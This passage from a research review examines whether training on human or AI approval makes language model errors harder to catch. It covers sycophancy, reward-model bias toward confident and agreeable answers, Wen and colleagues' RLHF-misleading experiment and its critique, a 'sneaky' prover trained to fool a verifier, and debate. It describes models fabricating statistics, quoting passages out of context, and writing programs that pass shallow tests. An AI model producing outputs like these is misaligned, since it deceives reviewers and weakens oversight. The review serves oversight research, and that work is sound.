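The researchers then used instructions that the crowdworkers couldn't see to make the models write assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated how many answers contained factual errors, and did so by more when the answers were assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

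Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this may partly be because good answers sound more assertive. There is also preliminary evidence that training affects assertiveness. At the same rated quality, a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF was more assertive than the other models, though Hosking and colleagues caution that the models' training was not directly comparable.

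Raters may also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

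Sharma and colleagues also wrote up 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

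These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had told a model to agree with the user and picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The endorsements are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary answers mislead people, but a reasonable imitation of what strong optimization might produce.

How much raters like agreement also depends on who they are and what they see. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three.

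In many of the cases where raters preferred agreement, the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. So the approval condition can hold for one group of raters but not another.

Shapira and colleagues studied how such preferences turn into rewards. The rewards depend on which answer raters choose, the agreeing one or the correcting one, and on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine such pairs, but favour correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth (invented numbers). Agreement wins in nine of the ten pairs, but a reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives correction the higher average reward, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences in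 the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested the approval condition directly for one well-known flaw, sycophancy. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they then used best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on those questions and decreased on the others.

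A user who already knows the right answer can easily spot this kind of error. It counts as hidden when the rater shares the user's misconception or can't check the answer.

Many current reward models still favour confidence and agreement. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including one that led a public ranking. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer made the models an average of 22.6% less accurate at picking it over a wrong one. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model could answer correctly, the models favoured a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

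Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity. The same approach failed for sycophancy because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. An older reward model also had a bias towards long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized correct answers for being long.

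Reward models can also pick up preferences that people don't share. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise a score. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether reward models agree with people on 1,000 pairs in which people chose the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Errors that survive only because of such quirks are grader-shaped, but a human reviewer may well catch them. Confidence and agreement are more worrying for human review because they can sway the reviewer too.

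### Errors that optimization removes

Optimizing for approval can also get rid of errors. In the first version of the warehouse example, flawed plans fall from 30 to 12.5 per 100, and the number that reviewers miss falls too. Someone relying on the approved plans is better off, even though reviewers now catch only 10% of flawed plans, down from 57%.

Real models also improve in this way. Wen and colleagues found that, after RLHF, programs contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among ordinary answers, the chosen answers were less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model came to repeat such mistakes more often and to tailor its feedback more to the user's tastes.

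How many errors optimization removes depends on what the score rewards. Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the best one. When the Claude 2 reward model chose, about 75% of the answers to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have reduced that to about 25%. Optimizing with the reward model did reduce sycophancy, but it left many errors that a better judge would have removed.

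Optimizing for approval can also reduce missed errors at first and then increase them. In the version of the warehouse example where reviewers approve 95% of hidden-flaw plans, they miss 13.5 flawed plans per 100 at the first review and 12.8 at the second. The number then rises to 13.1 at the third and 13.7 at the fourth, and is above 47 by the time hidden-flaw plans are as common as sound ones. The approval rate does not reflect this reversal, because it rises at every review, from 76.5% to 87% to 90%, and eventually approaches 95%.

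## Did RLHF make models more convincing when they are wrong?

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this with human reviewers. They trained two small language models to maximize scores that stood in for human approval, then had people judge answers from before and after the training. Reviewers accepted many more of the wrong answers that came from the trained models. But the reading-question part of the experiment has a serious flaw, because the reward model never saw the text the questions were about. When critics gave the reward model the text and made several other changes, training made the language model more accurate instead. The programming results have held up better.

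### The tasks and the reviewers

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four choices, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model chose one and argued for it. Reviewers saw the question, both choices, the argument and the passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few reviewers could read the whole passage in that time, so most had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument.

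The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles. Reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The website blocked copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

Wen and colleagues hired and trained 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. They kept 35 readers and 10 programmers, dropping people who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the programmers were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. These participants were probably harder to mislead than the anonymous users whose ratings are often used to train models.

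Wen and colleagues converted each reviewer's verdict and confidence level into a probability that the output was correct. Only probabilities above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

### Three scores to train against

Wen and colleagues first trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise each model's score.

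The reading task had two experiments, each with its own reward model. The task-specific model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments. The general model learned from 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

No collection of human verdicts was large enough to train a reward model for the programming task, so Wen and colleagues watched how their reviewers worked. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, which is why the training score used only the two easiest tests, those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

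That score correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59. Two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the two tests predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer did. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

The reinforcement learning used no human ratings, so the programming errors were shaped by the grader. They are evidence about human approval only because the grader imitated hurried reviewers.

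### What happened to the reviewers' verdicts

Correctness barely moved in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after | Reviewers who made more errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
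| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong on two-answer reading questions 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain an increase in the rate. Without this restriction, a model that learned to answer the easy questions would be left with errors on the hard ones, and reviewers might miss more of those errors because the questions were harder.

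It also makes the sample smaller. Each experiment used 250 questions. On 200 of them the model was either right both times or wrong both times, in equal numbers, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 wrong outputs. A simple calculation that treats the verdicts as independent gives each increase a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. All three increases are larger than that, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The two reading experiments began with the same model, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other.

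Task-specific training seems to have made reviewers reject more right answers as well as accept more wrong ones, so the arguments had apparently become a worse guide to which answers were right. If about half of the answers were wrong, the 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted would have raised overall approval by about 12 points on its own, but approval rose by only 6.

The reviewers also became more confident in their mistakes. They approved more wrong answers to reading questions with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in approvals at 75% confidence, perhaps because people who know a problem is hard hesitate to call any solution free of bugs. The payment scheme discouraged "unsure" verdicts, so Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence levels as real probabilities.

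### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. When asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals could do, the model wrongly answered both times that it would bring publishers more money. Before training, it supported this answer with a loose argument about savings and subscription fees. After training, it used what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, and a reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

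The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, which reviewers spotted easily. The trained model argued more consistently and made subtler errors about cause and effect. It also quoted real fragments of a passage that appeared to support the wrong answer, so checking that a quotation is in the text doesn't help a reviewer much.

Wrong programs changed in a different way. In one problem, people queue for 25-ruble cinema tickets with notes of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must decide whether the clerk can give everyone change. The starting model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and a reviewer noticed the problem immediately. The trained model's program included that check. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests a reviewer wrote.

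This was typical of the examples Wen and colleagues examined. Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the reviewer's first test, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests, which training had prepared the programs to pass.

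A wrong program can also become harder to catch because it is closer to correct, which is less worrying. A program that fails on one unusual input is harder to reject than one that fails on every input. The published examples are mixed. In two of them, the trained model's program passed a smaller share of the full tests than the starting model's (26.8% against 58.3% in one case). In two others it passed a larger share, including one where the starting model's program passed none. The average share of tests passed across all the wrong programs would show how much of the effect this explains.

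### Checks on effort and on the training score

The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the model's answers after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

However, these times are close to the ten-minute limit. A program that takes longer to understand will hinder a reviewer more if they are about to run out of time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit or the reviewers' skill, so their results apply to fairly skilled people in a hurry.

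To test whether the training scores were responsible, they also ran a control in which they trained the models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Reviewers judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect scores.

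For programming this is a clean comparison, because the two versions differ only in how many tests a program had to pass. It is less clean for reading, because the imperfect scores rewarded both the answer and the argument, while the control rewarded only the answer. Wen and colleagues report that the control's explanations were generally unconvincing and left reviewers unsure. This shows that a model doesn't learn to argue well when it gets no reward for doing so. A score that checked the answer accurately and also rewarded good arguments might still have made the remaining errors more convincing.

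### The reward model never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they reran the code for the reading task, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that came with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known. Chandna and colleagues traced the cause and published the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). It appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had accepted the original paper a year earlier.

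They found that the training code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened story contained enough information to settle the question, and the answer was no in about 86–88% of cases. GPT-4o can be wrong about this too, but it picked the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full story. So on most questions, the model in training could do little more than guess and make the guess sound good.

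The reward models received even less information: the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't check whether a quotation was real or whether a character had done what the argument claimed. Two equally persuasive arguments would get about the same reward even if one was for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Training could therefore easily favour persuasive arguments, but it had almost no way to favour correct ones.

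Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention this. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs for the model in training, which was given the beginning of it. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The problem affects what can be concluded from the experiment. Wen and colleagues had distinguished their work from earlier studies in which researchers deliberately caused misleading behaviour through special instructions, training examples or rewards. They said the behaviour in their models came from standard practice, and they found that a detector that works on one of the deliberate cases did little better than chance on their models. Chandna and colleagues think the reading experiments are closer to the deliberate kind. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback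 creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The training score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then changed several things at once.

- Both the model in training and the reward model received the full story.
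- Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, replaced Llama 2, which can't take in more than 4,096 tokens.
- The model reasoned first and gave its answer afterwards, where the original had answered first and then justified the answer.
- A new prompt told the reward model to judge whether the argument and the answer were correct.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The score now rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) had disappeared.

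To find out which change was responsible, they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, so it was very likely access to the story that allowed the model to become accurate. But the score still no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop that, though Chandna and colleagues did not test them separately. They consider the original result fragile either way, because a more modern model or a modest gain in realism would be enough to remove it.

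That conclusion depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues use the term for a score that rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues mainly found that wrong answers became harder for people to reject, which can happen even when accuracy stays level or improves. A model that is right half the time throughout training but argues increasingly well for its wrong answers would not be reward hacking under Chandna and colleagues' definition.

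Besides adding realism, the new prompts may have helped the reward model catch invented quotations, which were one of the main ways the original model misled people. The prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust quotations that fail. If those marks remained when the story was hidden, the reward model could still rely on them, which might explain why the reward hacking didn't return.

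Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not show any of the new answers to human reviewers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that a claim about misleading humans typically needs some validation with humans and shouldn't rest on AI judges alone. The repaired experiment shows that RLHF can make a model much more accurate at this task, but by that standard it leaves open how convincing people would find the model's remaining errors.

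According to the same paper, causal claims need a different kind of evidence: researchers should change the suspected cause and test other explanations. The original reading experiments do badly by this standard. They provide good evidence that people were misled, but their design can't separate the effect of ordinary RLHF from that of hiding the story, which is an obvious alternative explanation.

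### The reply

Another online version of the critique includes a reply from the original authors that the conference version leaves out. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known weakness to study it. They did not tell the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it, and they argue that a reward with loopholes doesn't make every resulting behaviour intentional.

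They also defend the setup as realistic. Popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do the same. Hiding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

The point about intention is fair, since a model can learn to mislead from a bad score even if nobody intends it to. The description as a model organism is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which contrasted its approach with a study that "uses brittle rewards designed to be hacked". So readers had good reason to think the flaws in the scores were the ordinary flaws of human judgement.

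The argument about hurried people has some force, but the reward model was less able to check an answer than any hurried reviewer in the experiment, because the reviewers had the passage and could look up a quotation in seconds. Chandna and colleagues report that the first author pointed to earlier work on debate, where the human judges didn't have the full text of the story either. But those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and without the story or the tool, a judge can only go by how the argument sounds.

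### What remains of each result

It is undisputed that people accepted more of the wrong answers from these training runs, but the three settings support different conclusions about training on approval.

The reading result with the general reward model is now weak evidence about RLHF in general, because it shows what happens when neither the model nor the score has access to the facts. In the repaired experiment, 28 out of 100 answers were still wrong. Even if those errors had been persuasive enough for reviewers to accept them all, fewer would have got through than in the original experiment, where about half of the answers were wrong and reviewers accepted 70% of those, or about 35 out of 100 answers. Someone who relies on the answers would therefore be better off.

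Nobody has published a rerun with the task-specific reward model. That model has the same flaw in a slightly worse form, because it also learned from human verdicts without seeing the story. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why this setting would avoid the problem, and it is hard to think of one. The result from this setting should count for no more than the other reading result until somebody fixes the flaw and repeats the experiment.

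The programming result is the strongest of the three, though the critics found problems here too. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly 30–35% of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit might push a model towards dense code, which people find harder to read, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The control supports their view if it used the same limits, as seems likely, because reviewers were misled much less in the control, where the score required programs to pass every test.

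The programming result also supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The training score came from two easy tests, not a model of human ratings, so this was not RLHF in the usual sense. Only ten people reviewed the programs, and the statistical test across reviewers barely passed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.049). A more careful claim is that when a model was trained to pass the quick checks people tend to make, people caught its wrong programs less often. The warehouse example works in much the same way.

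### The combination that is missing

The reading experiments can be sorted by who had access to the full story.

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the full story | Repaired experiment: accuracy rises from 49% to 72% | No published result |
| Model sees only the beginning | No published result | Original: accuracy flat and reviewers misled more. Rerun with new model and prompts: accuracy near chance, no reward hacking |

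The control that rewarded true correctness is a rough substitute for the lower left cell. The model presumably saw only the beginning of each story, but its score depended on whether its answer was correct, and accuracy rose. The upper right cell, where the model has the facts and the judge does not, has no such substitute. Of the four cells, it is the closest to a planner that has more information than the people who approve its plans.

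Chandna and colleagues doubt that Llama 2 would have resorted to reward hacking if it had been able to read the full stories, because it could have gained so much by being truthful. In their repaired experiment that was true. But truthfulness raises the score only if the reward model can recognise it or if true answers are easier to argue for, and only the second condition can hold when the reward model hasn't read the story.

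Suppose a reader who hasn't read the story finds the argument for the right answer more convincing on 70 questions out of 100, and the argument for the wrong answer more convincing on the other 30 (these numbers are invented). A model that optimizes hard for that reader's approval will pick the more convincing side every time. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 70%, which looks like healthy training. But its 30 remaining errors would all be on questions where the wrong answer sounds better, so the reader would accept nearly all of them, and the false positive rate would rise along with accuracy.

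Access to the story could shift these numbers in either direction. The model can support right answers with quotes that a reader with the passage can confirm, but it can also support wrong answers by quoting the story out of context.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a theoretical analysis by Lang and colleagues of a similar gap, in which the person giving feedback for RLHF sees only part of what a system does. Training can then produce "deceptive inflation", in which the system's performance looks better than it is, or "overjustification", in which the system gives up some real performance to make a better impression. In that analysis, the reward model has access to everything, although the human did not. The 2025 paper proposes, for one special case, showing the reward model only what the human saw. This complicates the charge that hiding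 the story was simply a bug. If the raters had no access to the story, a reward model without it represents their judgments more faithfully, though it can also miss errors they would have needed the story to notice.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) comes closer to the missing case. It treats training as a game between an AI agent and a monitor that sees only part of the evidence. It also points out that most tests for deception examine finished models, so they reveal little about how deception develops when a model trains repeatedly against an evaluator's feedback. The missing reading experiment would show how it develops, if human reviewers judged the answers at the end.

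### Later experiments with AI judges and weak tests

No published study seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment. Several studies from 2026 address related questions using an AI judge or a set of tests instead of people, which is cheaper and makes it clear what the score rewards.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematical problems with an AI judge's verdict as the reward. In ordinary training, the reward went up while accuracy went down, as in the original reading experiment. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less reliable, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. A judge can in principle check every step of a mathematical answer, so this pattern can occur without a hidden story. When a second model argued against the answers, the judge's reliability stayed stable.

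A model's failure to improve is not enough to blame the judge, because the model may be unable to learn the task. The critics made this point about a model that had only a tenth of the story. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) separates these explanations with a control like Wen and colleagues', which trains the same models on the correct verdicts. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not become more accurate under an AI judge but improved by 5.4 percentage points in the control, so the judge was at fault. A smaller model showed no detectable improvement under either, so its results don't show whether the judge was at fault.

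The errors in that study's wrong answers can be obvious. In one answer, the model worked through a problem fluently but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The AI judge, several times larger than the model, accepted it. A person who checked the sum would reject the answer immediately, so results with AI judges can't replace results with human reviewers.

For programming, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) varied only the tests that determined the reward, as Wen and colleagues' control had done. It compared training on a weaker set of tests with training on a stronger one in three families of models. The weaker tests rewarded wrong programs, but the share of wrong programs they rewarded reached its long-run level within the first few training steps and then stopped growing. The same wrong outputs also appeared in samples from the models before this training. In this case, the weak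 tests seem to have preserved existing errors without teaching the models new ones.

This doesn't contradict the programming result, because the study measures how many wrong programs pass the tests, not how hard they are for a person to catch. But it does give a reason for caution about relying on tests to decide which programs are wrong. For one family of models, the researchers examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that only about half were actually wrong. If the full tests in APPS are similarly strict, some of the "wrong" programs that reviewers accepted may have been acceptable. That would affect the false positive rates before and after training, but it would explain the increase only if the trained model wrote more of these programs.

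## What happens to errors when a model is trained on purpose to fool a checker?

The misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were a by-product of training on imperfect scores, none of which rewarded a model for being wrong as such. In the same year, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately trained a model to write wrong solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept as correct (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). The flaws became subtler as training went on. A small pilot study suggests that they also became harder for people to catch, even though human judgement played no part in the training.

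### Two roles and a checker

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to make correct solutions easier to check, a property they call legibility, and they used the deceptive solutions to make the checker harder to fool. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that checks them the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used only about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Neither had gone through extensive further training, so the prover's first mistakes were closer to purely natural errors than ChatGPT's were.

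Kirchner and colleagues looked for two properties. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trained to fool it. They expected only to approach these ideals.

Training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. The researchers know the final answer to every problem, so a program can label the solutions.
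2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. It is a single model that receives one of two prompts. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their original state and start again. A trick that fooled the last verifier is then less likely to fool the next one.

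To calculate the reward, they took the verifier's score for a solution and subtracted the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V is the result, the rewards were:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpful role, V above 0 | V | −V |
| Sneaky role, V above 0 | −V | V |
| Either role, V at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

When a prover in the helpful role gives a wrong solution that scores above average, its reward falls as the solution becomes more convincing. In ordinary RLHF, its reward would rise. The helpful role therefore discourages approval-shaped errors, but only because the researchers know the right answers. They expect the method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

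In the early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It needed more training to do this as the rounds went on. This result depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced gibberish, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

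Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave the same fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit its role, but it worked less well. They suspect that solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A person who practises on planted errors could pick up the same kind of shortcut.

### How the flaws changed

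In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the work, shows sneaky solutions from two rounds. The round 1 solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9, but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The round 3 solution states that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, but then multiplies 3 by 5, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that it used the wrong number.

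Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by having GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. In later rounds, the worst portion of a wrong solution still got a very low rating, but the average rating across portions rose. The flaws had become more local, with one bad step in otherwise sound work.

These errors are planted, because the researchers used the sneaky prompt to request a subtle flaw. They are also grader-shaped, because training kept the flaws that the verifier accepted. They aren't strategic, because the researchers, not the model, chose the goal.

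In the pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each sneaky solution. They labelled a fairly high share correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. The paper shows the figures only in a chart and calls the study "potentially flawed" because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Contractors who grew tired of the task would do worse in later rounds whatever the solutions were like. Practice would have the opposite effect and could hide part of a real decline.

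The same contractors also judged solutions from a prover that had no assigned role and was trained only to raise the verifier's score. Their accuracy on these solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This makes tiredness a less likely explanation for their decline in accuracy on sneaky solutions, though there were too few contractors to rule it out.

The result for the score-only prover is interesting because its reward is the closest to ordinary RLHF. In each round, it trained until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. But the comparison covers only the ends of the rounds, so it doesn't show whether people found its errors harder to catch than the starting model's.

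Kirchner and colleagues' main study was much larger and better designed, but it left out the sneaky solutions. Seventy-five contractors judged solutions in random order, with 45 seconds each and no calculator or scratch paper. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

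There is good evidence that the effects of training against a machine checker carry over to people for helpful solutions, but only weak evidence for deceptive ones. Even the good evidence is about overall accuracy. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, and the published figures don't separate the wrong solutions people accepted from the right ones they rejected.

### Training for correct answers alone

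For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to reach the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors in the main study judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as on less optimized ones. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer is most needed.

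A program set this reward by comparing the final answer with the known one. Human approval played no part, so a solution with a wrong answer earned nothing for looking right. The model's mistakes were natural errors, but they appeared in work that people could no longer follow. The reward didn't encourage clear writing, and the small penalty for drifting from the starting model was evidently too weak to keep the writing clear.

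Training can therefore make errors harder to catch without rewarding persuasion, by making the model's work harder to read. How much less clear the work becomes probably depends on the task and the length of training.

A more recent paper, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), found a small effect in the same direction. An AI judge rated how easy each model's reasoning was to follow. Training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning of the methods compared, 2.1 points below the untrained model.

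Text that is easy to read isn't necessarily easy to check for mistakes. The round 3 solution about Shawna's father, for example, is easy to follow but wrong. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers use "legibility" for both qualities, and that Kirchner and colleagues define it by how well a weak checker can reject bad answers.

### What checkable solutions cost

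The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on correctness alone.

Whether checkability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many more errors people catch. Out of 100 problems, the checkable prover gets 40 wrong and the more accurate one gets 20 wrong. If reviewers accept 20% of the checkable prover's wrong solutions and 40% of the other's (invented rates), eight wrong solutions get through either way. The checkable prover lets fewer errors through only if reviewers accept its wrong solutions less than half as often as the other's. Reviewers are also less likely to reject a correct solution when they can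 follow it.

Kim and Lee try to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator's versions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained much as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs. Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test the solutions on people. They also acknowledge that the comparison prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of the gap.

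A translator that keeps every answer also keeps the wrong ones, and in the formal version of Kim and Lee's game, it gets more reward for making them convincing, just as the sneaky role does. In their experiments, the translator instead loses reward when its translation of a wrong answer scores well above average, which again requires knowing the right answer during training.

### One persuasive adviser or two

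In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) optimized arguments for persuasiveness without training the models that wrote them, called advisers here. They used questions from QuALITY, the collection Wen and colleagues also used. The advisers could read the story, but the judge could not. A tool marked which of the advisers' quotations came from the story.

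In what Khan and colleagues call consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is right half the time. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. To make an adviser more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n sampling, in which the adviser writes several versions of each argument, usually up to 16, and another model picks the most convincing one. In some setups, the adviser also revised its argument in response to critiques.

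With a single adviser, the judge's accuracy is

 accuracy = ½ [a + (1 − b)]

where a is the share of right advice that the judge accepts and b is the false positive rate. An adviser so persuasive that the judge always agrees has a = b = 1, and accuracy is 50%. Before that point, persuasion lowers accuracy whenever it raises b by more than it raises a.

Khan and colleagues found that with AI judges, selecting for persuasiveness helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and the judges' accuracy fell. They suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, so their arguments for incorrect answers have more room to improve.

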